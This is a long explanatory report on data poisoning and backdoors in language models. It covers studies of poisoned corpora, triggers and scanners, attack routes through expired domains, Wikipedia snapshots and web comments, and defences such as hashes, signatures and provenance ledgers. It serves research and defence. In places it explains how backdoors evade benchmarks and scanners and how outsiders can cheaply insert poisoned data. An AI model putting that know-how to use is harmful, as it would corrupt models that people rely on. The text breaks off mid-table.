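Some poisoning needs no trigger, because the attacker only wants the model to repeat falsehoods about a subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. They replaced set amounts of its text with medical misinformation, trained models on the result and compared them with models trained on the original. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each answer judged whether it could harm a patient.

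The smallest amount of poisoned data was 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, reports that harmful answers then rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them. The increase was modest, but the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned one.

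Supplementary counts by Alber and colleagues show that some medical subjects are much rarer than others in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest, so an attacker who writes about a rare drug has fewer accurate pages to outweigh.

Alber and colleagues also built a check on the models' answers. It flags medical statements that are not supported by a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. That share would be lower in ordinary use if harmful passages were rarer than in the test. The check may also flag true statements that are missing from the graph, such as one about a new drug.

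The check works the same way whether a falsehood came from an attacker, an outdated web page or a hallucination. It is therefore useful for protecting patients, but a flagged answer is not evidence of poisoning.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did as well on these tests as clean ones. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a group of general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of computer tasks without the trigger.

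A model's average score can hide a backdoor even when some test questions contain the trigger. For example, a model might normally score 80% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions. If ten of those questions happen to contain the trigger and the model gets all ten wrong, it loses about eight correct answers, and its score falls by about 0.08 percentage points. A different random sample of 10,000 questions would typically change the score by about 0.4 points anyway.

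More often the trigger will not turn up at all. Suppose it appears in a fraction *q* of the prompts that a tester might use, and the tester draws *m* of them at random. The probability of meeting it at least once is:

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^m$$

For a 95% chance of at least one bad answer, *m* must be about 3/*q*. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the tester needs about 3 million prompts. If the backdoor works on only one triggered prompt in ten, the number rises to 30 million. A person or program must also recognise the bad answer among millions of good ones. This is easy if the bad answer is gibberish, but much harder if it is code with one subtle security flaw.

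Those figures assume that the trigger occurs in ordinary prompts, but an attacker can choose one that never does. Even a tester who knew that the trigger was ten lower-case letters long would have 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, strings to search. Trying them all at a million a second would take nearly four and a half years.

Tests can also miss a trigger that is common in one place and rare elsewhere. With the file-path trigger, a laboratory that tests an agent on invented files may never use the company's name, while an employee of that company may type it every day. Testing a model on the files and requests of the people who will use it would help here, but not with a trigger that the attacker intends to supply later.

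### How scanners search for a trigger

A scanner can try to reconstruct a trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. In the usual approach, called trigger inversion, the scanner adds a candidate phrase to many harmless prompts and checks whether the model's answers all change in the same way. It then adjusts the phrase to strengthen the effect and repeats the process.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, describes one such test for language models. The scanner searches simultaneously for a trigger and the output it causes. It scores a model by the share of harmless prompts that produce the suspected output when the suspected trigger is inserted. A high score is suspicious because few innocent phrases make a model give the same answer to unrelated questions.

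This approach works better for image classifiers, which have a limited number of possible answers that a scanner can try one by one. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 or more. There are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences of ten tokens, so no program can try them all.

An attacker can also make the search harder. The *TrojAI* tests include a backdoor that needs two phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The model is also trained to ignore either phrase alone, so a scanner that finds only one gets no sign of progress. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on a backdoor that was activated by fine-tuning the model rather than by any text.

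Other researchers look for signs of a trigger inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler components called features. In models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, but disabling certain other features could suppress it. The researchers also knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which someone investigating a suspicious model usually cannot do.

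### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that checks models for poisoning without being given the trigger or examples of the bad behaviour. Trying every possible trigger is impossible, but the scanner avoids most of that search because language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. The poisoned models in the study repeated poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones.

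The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, and a poisoned model will often reproduce some of its poisoned examples.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Score each piece by its effect on the model's internal activity and answers, and keep the ten most suspicious.
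4. Add each of the ten to ordinary prompts and measure whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate *x* and a set *P* of ordinary prompts *p*, the scanner calculates:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The Greek letters are weights, and a low total is suspicious. The first term measures attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of other parts. A low value means that the candidate has little effect on the processing of the rest of the prompt, which is suspicious because poisoned models tend to process a trigger separately. The second term is based on entropy, a measure of randomness, and is low when the model's next output has become nearly certain. The third is low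 when the model's normal answer has become improbable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded two that were already poisoned.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged as poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Poisoned to write insecure computer code | 6 | 5 |
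| Clean | 13 | 0 |

These are good results for a method that doesn't require training the model further. In the five missed cases with a fixed sentence, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it in the top ten. The candidates it tried hardly changed the model's behaviour, so these poisoned models looked clean.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. The difference between a false positive rate of 0.1% and one of 10% would matter a great deal for a public repository with many thousands of models.

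The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot use it. It works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase that always produces the same response. For the insecure-code backdoor, the last step used a program that finds security flaws, so the researchers had to decide what kind of misbehaviour to measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges most of these limits and recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

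Another assumption, that the model will leak the poisoned examples it was trained on, may matter more for poisoned web pages. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, and did not show that a model would leak 250 poisoned documents from a pretraining corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, let alone after further training on clean data.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea of leakage on a different kind of backdoor. Its trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series such as Harry Potter, with no particular phrase required. The researchers let the poisoned model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about a Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and that question would not have activated it. The researchers did not reproduce Microsoft's full set of 510 settings,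 so this is not a complete test of the scanner. But a backdoor based on meaning may leave no repeated phrase for the scanner's second step to find.

A trigger is easier to find if inexact versions of it also work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words could also produce harmful answers. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted mostly stayed inactive when the team tried similar but incorrect triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact phrase.

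### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

Once a developer knows that a model misbehaves, they must find the examples responsible. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, searching the corpus for it may be enough. If the developer knows only the bad output, leaked text can provide a starting point.

Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 leaked outputs from 12 poisoned versions of a small Microsoft model. They converted each output and each training example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched each output to the training example with the most similar embedding. Among the closer matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. An investigator with access to the fine-tuning data could use such matches to find the poisoned records and look up where they came from.

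A match shows that the model has probably memorised an example, but not that the example caused the bad behaviour. To test the cause directly, a developer would train the model again without the suspected examples. If *B*(*D*) is the rate of bad behaviour after training on dataset *D*, the effect of a group of examples *S* is:

$$I(S) = B(D) - B(D \setminus S)$$

The last term is the rate after training on everything except *S*. Retraining a large model for every suspected group would take far too much compute, so data attribution methods estimate this effect.

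Estimates of a single document's effect can be misleading when an attack uses many similar documents. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents planted a backdoor. Removing one would leave 249, which would probably work just as well, so the measured effect of each document would be close to zero. Removing 150 would leave 100, which was too few to plant the backdoor. The documents caused the backdoor as a group, even though no single one was necessary. If the attacker had planted 500, an investigator could remove half of them and retrain the model, and the backdoor could still work.

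Tracing also requires the developer to have kept the exact data used in training. A company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data, so the fragments the model leaks may be its only evidence of what the poisoned examples contained. Even with the complete dataset, a developer can trace only which records were responsible. Finding out who supplied them, and whether that person meant harm, requires a record of where each one came from.

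## Where do training data come from, and where would a security perimeter run?

When someone alters a customer record without permission, investigators can start with a short list of suspects, because only certain people could reach the database. The organisation's security perimeter, the boundary between the systems it controls and trusts and everything else, keeps that list short. A developer who traces a backdoor to 250 web pages has no such list. We can see why by following training data from their sources to a finished model and looking for a place to put the boundary.

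### What a perimeter assumes

The online shop's customer database sits behind a firewall, a program that blocks every connection the shop has not approved. Staff log in with their own accounts, and each account can read or change only certain records. These protections work if the shop knows every way into the database and can tell who is using each account. The shop also assumes that outside activity is more suspicious than inside activity.

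Many companies no longer treat everything on their own network as safe, since staff work from home and data sit in rented cloud storage. They check every request separately, wherever it comes from, an approach known as zero trust. This tightens the boundary, but the checks still establish who is making a request and whether that person has permission.

Web crawling does not fit this model. The developer's own crawler requests each page, so the firewall lets the reply in. Each page is therefore a way in, and the developer usually knows a page's address but not its author. The developer then stores the text beside text that employees wrote, with the same protection.

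### One corpus, from the web to the model

Companies that sell access to large models usually publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes much more, including the data themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), its technical report on language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, describes a pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens called Dolma 3 Mix.

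About 76% of those tokens come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The institute's researchers started with 104 releases of the archive, up to the end of 2024, and reduced them in stages:

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the archive | 252.6 billion |
| After removing spam, adult pages, very short or long pages and text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
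| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Chosen for the training mix | 3.15 billion |

Spending one minute on each document in the last row would take a person about 26,000 years of full-time work, so programs made almost all of these decisions. One program scored each page for quality, and the researchers built it using examples of good text from four other datasets. One of these datasets, WildChat, consists of conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT, and two others consist largely of text from other companies' models. People and models outside the project therefore had some influence on which pages scored well.

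Removing copies saves computing power, but it also removes evidence. If the same paragraph appeared on 5,000 websites, the corpus may contain it once, with no sign that somebody had spread it. The researchers kept only the most recently crawled version from each group of near copies, which favours up-to-date text. But if someone had changed one sentence of a page shortly before the last crawl, the corpus would contain only the changed version. Common Crawl's archive would still have the earlier versions, but an investigator would need a reason to look there.

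The other 24% of the corpus consists of scientific PDFs, computer code, mathematical web pages, preprints (papers that researchers post before publication) and a tiny amount of Wikipedia. The preprints came from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, which in turn got them from another called RedPajama. The Wikipedia text came from an older corpus and dates from March 2023, more than two years before the institute released the model.

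This nesting is common. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the institute's previous model, OLMo 2, was pretrained on seven kinds of data from three earlier collections. Its web pages were the top-scoring tenth of a filtered version of a still larger collection. At each handover, the recipients could check that the files had arrived intact, but they would have had to repeat much of the previous team's work to check how it had chosen them.

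### What a company adds

Pretraining is only the first stage. Suppose the online shop downloads Olmo 3 and fine-tunes it to answer customers' emails. It uses a free dataset of polite conversations from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. It buys more conversations from a data vendor, whose workers write and rate replies. It adds several years of its own correspondence and has another company's model write examples about rare problems. After launch, it trains its model further on customers' ratings of the answers.

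Arrangements vary, but these are typical of the sources the finished model depends on:

| Source | Who can write to it | Who checks it | What record survives merging and deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone with a website, and often anyone who can comment on one | Automatic filters | At best, the address and date of one copy, but not who wrote each part |
| Wikipedia snapshot | Almost anyone | Volunteers and automatic tools, often after a change is live | The article and the snapshot date, but not the editors' names |
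| Shared dataset hub | Whoever uploads the dataset, and everyone who supplied its contents | The uploader, and users who happen to notice a problem | The dataset's name and perhaps its version |
| Paid annotators and data vendors | Workers with an account at the vendor | The vendor, often by comparing workers' answers | The vendor's name, while the worker's identity usually stays with the vendor |
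| Company records | Employees, customers and suppliers | Staff who need the record for their own work | A record number, unless the company removes it to protect privacy |
| User feedback | Any customer | Automatic checks for spam and abuse | Often only a total or an average |
| Text from another model | Whoever writes the prompts, and indirectly everyone whose data shaped that model | Filters or a further model | The model's name and perhaps the prompt |

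The shop could draw a perimeter around the folder that holds the merged dataset. It would then know exactly which employees could change the folder, but most of the people in the second column would never need to touch it.

Merging can also leave a misleading record. Suppose the same false claim about a product reaches the shop from a vendor's worker and in a customer's email. If the shop removes exact copies and happens to keep the vendor's version, its records will list only the vendor as the source.

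### Pages that change after someone has approved them

Much early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get examples into a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could do this without guessing which pages developers would collect. They found two ways, and each exploits a gap between when someone checks the data and when someone copies them.

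The first attack affects image datasets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of including the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million addresses, each with a caption, and everyone who uses it downloads the pictures from the original websites. Website owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops paying, someone else can rent the name and put different pictures at the same addresses. The list has not changed and the download works normally, but the user receives pictures that the dataset's makers never saw.

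Carlini and colleagues estimated that expired domains costing no more than $60 a year would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image worked 60% of the time, and attacks meant to make a safety filter treat a chosen image as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

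Older datasets were generally more exposed, because more of their domains had expired. But even a new dataset could be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

The researchers also checked whether people still downloaded these datasets. They rented some of the expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned.

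Carlini and colleagues also looked for earlier attacks and found none, but they examined only a few thousand of the 4.1 million affected domains, so they could have missed a small one. Their search shows that a changed file is weak evidence of poisoning. Within months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its pictures had changed, mostly for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as website owners resizing, replacing or removing them.

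### Wikipedia edits that outlive their correction

The second weakness is in the Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on instead of the live site. Twice a month, Wikipedia's operators copy every article to make a snapshot, which developers download. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it ten minutes later.

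The program copied articles in a predictable order, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach each one. Carlini and colleagues compared these estimates with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors reverted changes. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. An edit would miss the snapshot if it came after the program had copied the article or if someone reverted it before then. Allowing for both, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

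These figures describe how many articles were open to the attack, not how many an attacker would manage to change. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and blocks suspicious IP addresses, and someone who vandalised thousands of articles in a day would attract attention. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so they did not test these defences. But an attacker interested in a single obscure subject would have needed to change only a few articles.

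The researchers told the maintainers of all ten image datasets before publishing. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes of the pictures, short values that change if a picture changes, and the most popular download program can check them. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem with snapshots. The researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that volunteers' corrections could be added. They do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

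A revised version of the study lists three more large image datasets that appeared after the study was first released. None had hashes, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data pointed to expired domains. Dolma 3 avoids this weakness because it contains the text itself, so a change in a domain's ownership after the crawl cannot affect it. But an owner who changed a page before the crawl could still have influenced the dataset.

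### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only about 0.04% of the tokens in Dolma 3, so an attacker who could edit nothing else would reach very little of the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a much wider way in, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page from Common Crawl would end up in a training corpus:

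$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment is captured}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

Researchers scanned 181,857 web pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with their own in stored copies of the pages, so nothing went online. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed filters from the Dolma 3 project. Multiplying the three percentages suggests that a planted comment would survive both steps on about 0.13% of all the pages scanned.

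At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would need to try about 190,000 pages, and perhaps 6,400 of them would accept a comment. If those pages were spread across thousands of sites, each owner might see nothing unusual.

The filters did little to distinguish planted comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the altered pages. The filters give one score to a whole page, so a bad comment can enter the corpus along with a good article. Online advertisements never got in, because they usually load separately after the page opens and their text is missing from the version that Common Crawl saves.

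Graf and colleagues may have overestimated how many pages would accept a planted comment, because some sites block automated posting in ways that don't show up in a saved page. The target of 250 pages is also uncertain because it comes from the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

Text that gets into the corpus also may not change the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on data in which 0.001% of the tokens came from comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, then preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations shrank the gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. The comments numbered roughly 10,000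 for that model, but the same share of Dolma 3 would be more than a million. The experiment cannot show whether an attacker would need to match the number of comments or their share of the tokens.

Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In another test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change the trained model's beliefs. The developer's records might then list its own model as the source of a claim that began in a stranger's comment.

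### Labels that come from somebody else's program

Even a developer who inspects every file may rely on others for the labels. In their study of drift detectors, Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that a security company labels every new file correctly. In practice, many developers of malware detectors take their labels from antivirus programs. A common source is VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file and see which antivirus programs flag it. A developer might count a file as malicious if at least a set number of them do.

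These labels spread through public datasets. EMBER, which researchers have used to train and test several detectors, takes its labels from VirusTotal. BODMAS and SOREL-20M also draw at least partly on security vendors' verdicts. A model trained on one of these datasets learns the vendors' mistakes, even if the company training it has never dealt with an antivirus vendor.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could use this dependence. They used thirteen antivirus programs to stand in for a service like VirusTotal, and chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. For each target, they made altered versions that the antivirus programs labeled incorrectly but that still looked much like the original to a machine-learning model. They added these files, with their wrong labels, to the training data of eight detectors, then tested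 the detectors on the original programs.

On average, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets, even though the poisoned files for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. On clean test files, a standard measure of accuracy fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average, so a routine test would have shown almost no sign of the attack. The best of six defences reduced the attack's average success rate only to 82.14%.

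An auditor who compared the labels with the antivirus verdicts would find that they matched. Agreement among many antivirus programs is reassuring only if the programs make their mistakes independently. If 13 programs did so, and each was wrong about one file in 20, all 13 would be wrong about the same file less than once in 80 quadrillion files. But their mistakes are not independent when an attacker can test a file against every program and keep altering it.

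The experiment assumed that the poisoned files would reach the training data. A real developer might collect only some of the files on VirusTotal, or wait until the antivirus vendors corrected their verdicts. On the real VirusTotal, altered versions of harmless programs could exceed the usual thresholds for a malicious label. Altered malware received far fewer malicious verdicts, but Yang and colleagues describe this only as a potential risk.

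### The shared well

Before most of these experiments, Lohn (2021) made a broader argument about this kind of dependence in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief from Georgetown's CSET. Lohn points out that developers share datasets, pretrained models and code libraries because starting from nothing would cost too much. In 2016, for example, Google used machine learning to replace about 500,000 lines of code in its translation service with 500, but those 500 lines relied on a shared library of 2.5 million lines and on large datasets.

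Lohn's first concern is the number of people involved. Almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face's code by 2021, and that code depended on libraries with contributors of their own. Even if nearly all of them are honest, the risks add up. If a resource has *k* contributors and each has an independent probability *p* of being malicious, the probability that at least one is malicious is:

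$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each of 1,000 contributors to a resource has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 9.5%. For a product that relies on ten such resources, it is about 63%. These numbers are invented, and a malicious contributor must also get past reviewers. Still, a developer could not investigate 10,000 people, and Lohn considers it "virtually impossible" to find out who has shaped every component.

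Lohn also worries that contamination spreads to everything built on a shared resource, and he takes his examples from ordinary software. A volunteer maintained a library called Event-Stream, which programmers downloaded two million times a week. When he grew tired of the work, he handed the library to another volunteer, who added code to steal Bitcoin from users of one digital wallet. Programmers who had good reason to trust the first maintainer were now trusting somebody else. Expired domains create the same problem, because people go on trusting a name after its owner has changed.

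The comparison with software suggests that sharing can also improve security, because a popular library or public corpus can be inspected by many more people than the few employees with access to a private one. Researchers could study the weaknesses of LAION-400M and Dolma 3 because both datasets were public. Lohn wants developers to keep sharing, and recommends that governments identify the most important resources, pay for their upkeep and offer checked copies from a trusted source.

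But a model is harder to inspect than code. As Lohn notes, someone who publishes a pretrained model may leave out its training data, or publish a clean dataset after training on a poisoned one. The Allen Institute gives users far more to examine than most developers do, but even it describes its published training mixes as reconstructions of the data used to train its models. Users still have to trust that the reconstructions are accurate.

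### Records from inside the company

A company that trained only on its own data would remove some of the risk, since strangers could no longer reach the model by publishing a web page. It would still depend on its employees and contractors. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the workers who stalled or sabotaged labeling had permission to enter labels, so a perimeter would have let them through.

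Organisations with sensitive data can find the people who prepare it especially hard to supervise. The Belfer Center expects armed forces to need unusual datasets, such as labelled aerial images, and large numbers of non-experts or outside contractors to prepare them. Because the datasets are expensive, different branches will want to share them. One dishonest worker could then affect every system that uses the same dataset.

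Attackers can also steal an employee's access. Hawkins reports in *Becoming the trainer* that IBM's security testers, who imitate attackers for clients, have used stolen credentials to break into clients' training systems. Protecting passwords better would help prevent this.

The least obvious weakness is that outsiders write many internal records. An insurance company might keep its claims in an encrypted database that only trained staff can open, but customers wrote the accident descriptions and took the photographs. Suppose fraudsters send in hundreds of false claims, and the company pays most of them without noticing and records them as legitimate. If the company then trains a fraud detector on its past decisions, the model will learn that claims of this kind are normal. The access log will be accurate but show nothing suspicious, because honest clerks handled the claims.

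The fraudsters may have wanted only the money. If so, their false claims would not strictly be poisoning, because nobody intended to change a model. The company could not determine the motive from its records, and the detector would miss the same kinds of claims either way.

### Accurate records of an arranged situation

In all of these cases, something in the dataset is false or misleading on its own. In his Belfer Center report, Marcus Comiter describes a case in which every record can be accurate. An air force wants to train a model to recognise an enemy's aircraft by radar. It collects the radar signatures with its own equipment, encrypts them and keeps intruders out. But the enemy can change what the radar records by altering its aircraft while they are within range.

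The radar measures correctly and nobody tampers with its data, so every check on equipment, staff and storage will pass. The mistake is to assume that the aircraft will look the same in a war as they did when the air force recorded them. Comiter adds that the enemy might alter its aircraft without knowing that anyone is collecting data, merely because someone could be. As a partial precedent, American stealth aircraft often carry reflectors in peacetime that make them much easier to see on radar, partly to hide their true signatures.

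Something similar could happen to the online shop. Suppose a seller pays 500 people to buy his blender and give it five stars. The purchases and accounts are real, and the shop's records accurately describe what those customers did. But a recommendation model trained on those records will overestimate how much ordinary customers like the blender.

To discover the problem, the air force or the shop would need evidence beyond what the other side arranged. The air force might compare its recordings with photographs or with recordings from an earlier year. The shop might check how many buyers returned the blender, or whether they had ever bought anything else. Comiter advises developers to ask how an adversary could have influenced what each dataset describes. This advice is useful for radar, where the adversary is known and has few aircraft, but much harder to apply to 3 billion web pages on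 every subject.

### Is the perimeter obsolete?

Even with all these ways in, a perimeter is still useful for training data because tampering is still a threat. If anyone on the internet could edit the shop's merged dataset, an attacker could change exactly the examples he wanted after every check had been run, without writing comments and hoping they passed a filter. With a perimeter in place, he has to rely on less reliable methods, such as the comments that had roughly one chance in 750 of reaching the corpus.

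A perimeter also helps an investigation. If the shop can show that nobody has changed its dataset since January, the poison was either in the data when they arrived or came from someone with permission to add data. Otherwise, it would have to suspect everyone who could have reached the folder since then. The Belfer Center therefore recommends ordinary intrusion detection for central stores of datasets and models. Its warning that AI needs different security tools applies mainly to attacks that involve no intrusion.

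A perimeter cannot show that the data were sound when the developer let them in. A poisoned page is as harmful in an encrypted, carefully monitored archive as on an open forum, and employees may be less inclined to question it if they take the archive's strong protection as a sign of quality.

How much this matters depends on how much outside data the developer uses. A factory that trains a model on measurements from its own sensors has few contributors and can put most of the process inside a perimeter. The Allen Institute would have to give up the web pages that supply three quarters of its corpus to do the same. Most companies fall between the two.

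## Which safeguards work without a perimeter, and what does each miss?

A developer who trains on outside data needs safeguards that still help when an attacker has got past the perimeter or never had to cross it. Marshall and colleagues advise treating both the data and their provider as compromised, which is a useful starting point. Engineers can then work out what they could do about a compromise of each source.

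### Questions for a security review

Of the dozens of questions in Microsoft's guidance, the main ones for training data are who can contribute, how the company would notice a change, and whether it could trace and remove a bad record. These questions apply, for example, to the online shop's assistant for customers' emails, which learns partly from customers' ratings.

Anyone with an account at the shop can submit a rating. Marshall and colleagues suggest that engineers ask how they would attack such a source to harm a competitor. After a few minutes of this, the shop's engineers would probably decide to count only ratings from people who have bought something, so that each false rating costs the attacker money.

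Marshall and colleagues recommend measuring daily how the training data vary, to notice a change, and asking whether suppliers can report a break-in to their customers. They also list an older method, Reject on Negative Impact, in which the developer trains a model with and without some new data and rejects the data if adding them lowers accuracy on a trusted test. This might have caught the false customer flags that spoiled the shop's review filter, but it would miss a backdoor.

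To remove a bad record, the shop would need to know when it arrived, who supplied it and which models trained on it. Marshall and colleagues ask engineers whether they could find this out and, if not, whether that is a problem. A company might reasonably decide that it isn't a problem for a model that recommends blenders.

The 2019 guidance doesn't list the drawbacks of such controls. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a newer page mainly about prompts and agents, lists more complex systems, slower performance, and staff time spent on logs and approvals.

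### Hashes

A cryptographic hash lets a developer check that a file is the one its publisher released. The check has three steps:

1. The publisher runs the file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.
2. The publisher lists that number somewhere an attacker who changes the file cannot also change.
3. The developer downloads the file, runs the same formula and compares the two numbers.

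Changing a single comma in a file completely changes its SHA-256 value, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same value. The weak point is usually where the value is published. If it is on the same website as the file, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both.

In their May 2025 guidance on securing AI data, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand advise developers to discard any download that fails a hash check. This is safe but can waste usable data, because a strict check also rejects pictures that website owners have only resized.

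One hash for a whole dataset shows that something has changed, but not what. Hashing each document separately would let a developer identify which ones changed, and the hashes for all 3.15 billion documents in Dolma 3 would take up only about 100 gigabytes.

### Digital signatures

A hash doesn't show who published it. For that, the publisher creates a pair of keys, which are long numbers linked by a mathematical formula. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a file *x*, the publisher combines its hash *H*(*x*) with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key:

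$$\text{Verify}\big(K_{\text{public}},\, H(x),\, s\big) = \text{true}$$

A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. If the publisher has kept that key safe and the developer has the right public key, the signature proves that the file came from the publisher and hasn't changed since it was signed. The check doesn't test whether the file's contents are true.

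If the provider's server in the oil-futures example had automatically signed each day's prices, it would also have signed the figures the attacker changed in the database, and every customer's check would have succeeded.

The joint guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises the data sign the new version. It also recommends content credentials, which are signed records of the origin and edits of a picture or other media file, attached to the file itself. The agencies warn that these credentials do not show whether the content is true.

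### Provenance records

A provenance record describes where each piece of data came from and what people or programs did to it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping these records in a signed, append-only ledger, to which users can add entries but in which they cannot secretly change old ones. One way to build such a ledger is to include in each entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

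$$h_t = H\big(e_t \,\|\, h_{t-1}\big)$$

Here *e<sub>t</sub>* is the new entry, and the double bar joins the two pieces of data. If someone alters entry 40, its hash and every later hash change. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can then detect the alteration.

The shop's entry for a conversation might list its supplier, its arrival date, its own hash and the program that cleaned it. When the shop removes duplicates, it should keep the sources of all the copies. The agencies also want developers to save an edited example, such as a cropped picture, as a new entry. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the data.

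The ledger protects entries even if they are wrong. If a vendor credits one worker's conversations to another, the shop will have a permanent, signed record that names the wrong worker.

### Zero-trust access

The agencies also recommend zero-trust access, though they don't explain how to apply it to training data. Suppose a contractor wants to change a label in the shop's dataset. A zero-trust system would first confirm who she is, perhaps with a password and a code from her phone, and check that her computer meets the shop's security rules. It would then check that she has permission to edit that record, allow that one change and log it. Her next request would go through the same checks.

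The shop could limit the contractor's access to the batch she is labeling, give the training program read-only access to the data, and require a second person to approve new data. Someone who stole the contractor's password could then reach only that batch instead of the whole dataset. But zero trust only checks requests for access, so someone with a valid login can still submit poisoned data.

### Three attacks on the shop

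Suppose the shop faces three attacks. In the first, someone takes over the account that published a free dataset of polite conversations and replaces the file. In the second, the shop's crawler collects a web page about kettles that has contained false safety claims since the day it went online. In the third, a data vendor with an excellent reputation delivers 5,000 conversations, 60 of which a dishonest worker wrote to promote one brand.

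| Safeguard | Replaced dataset | False kettle page | Vendor's delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
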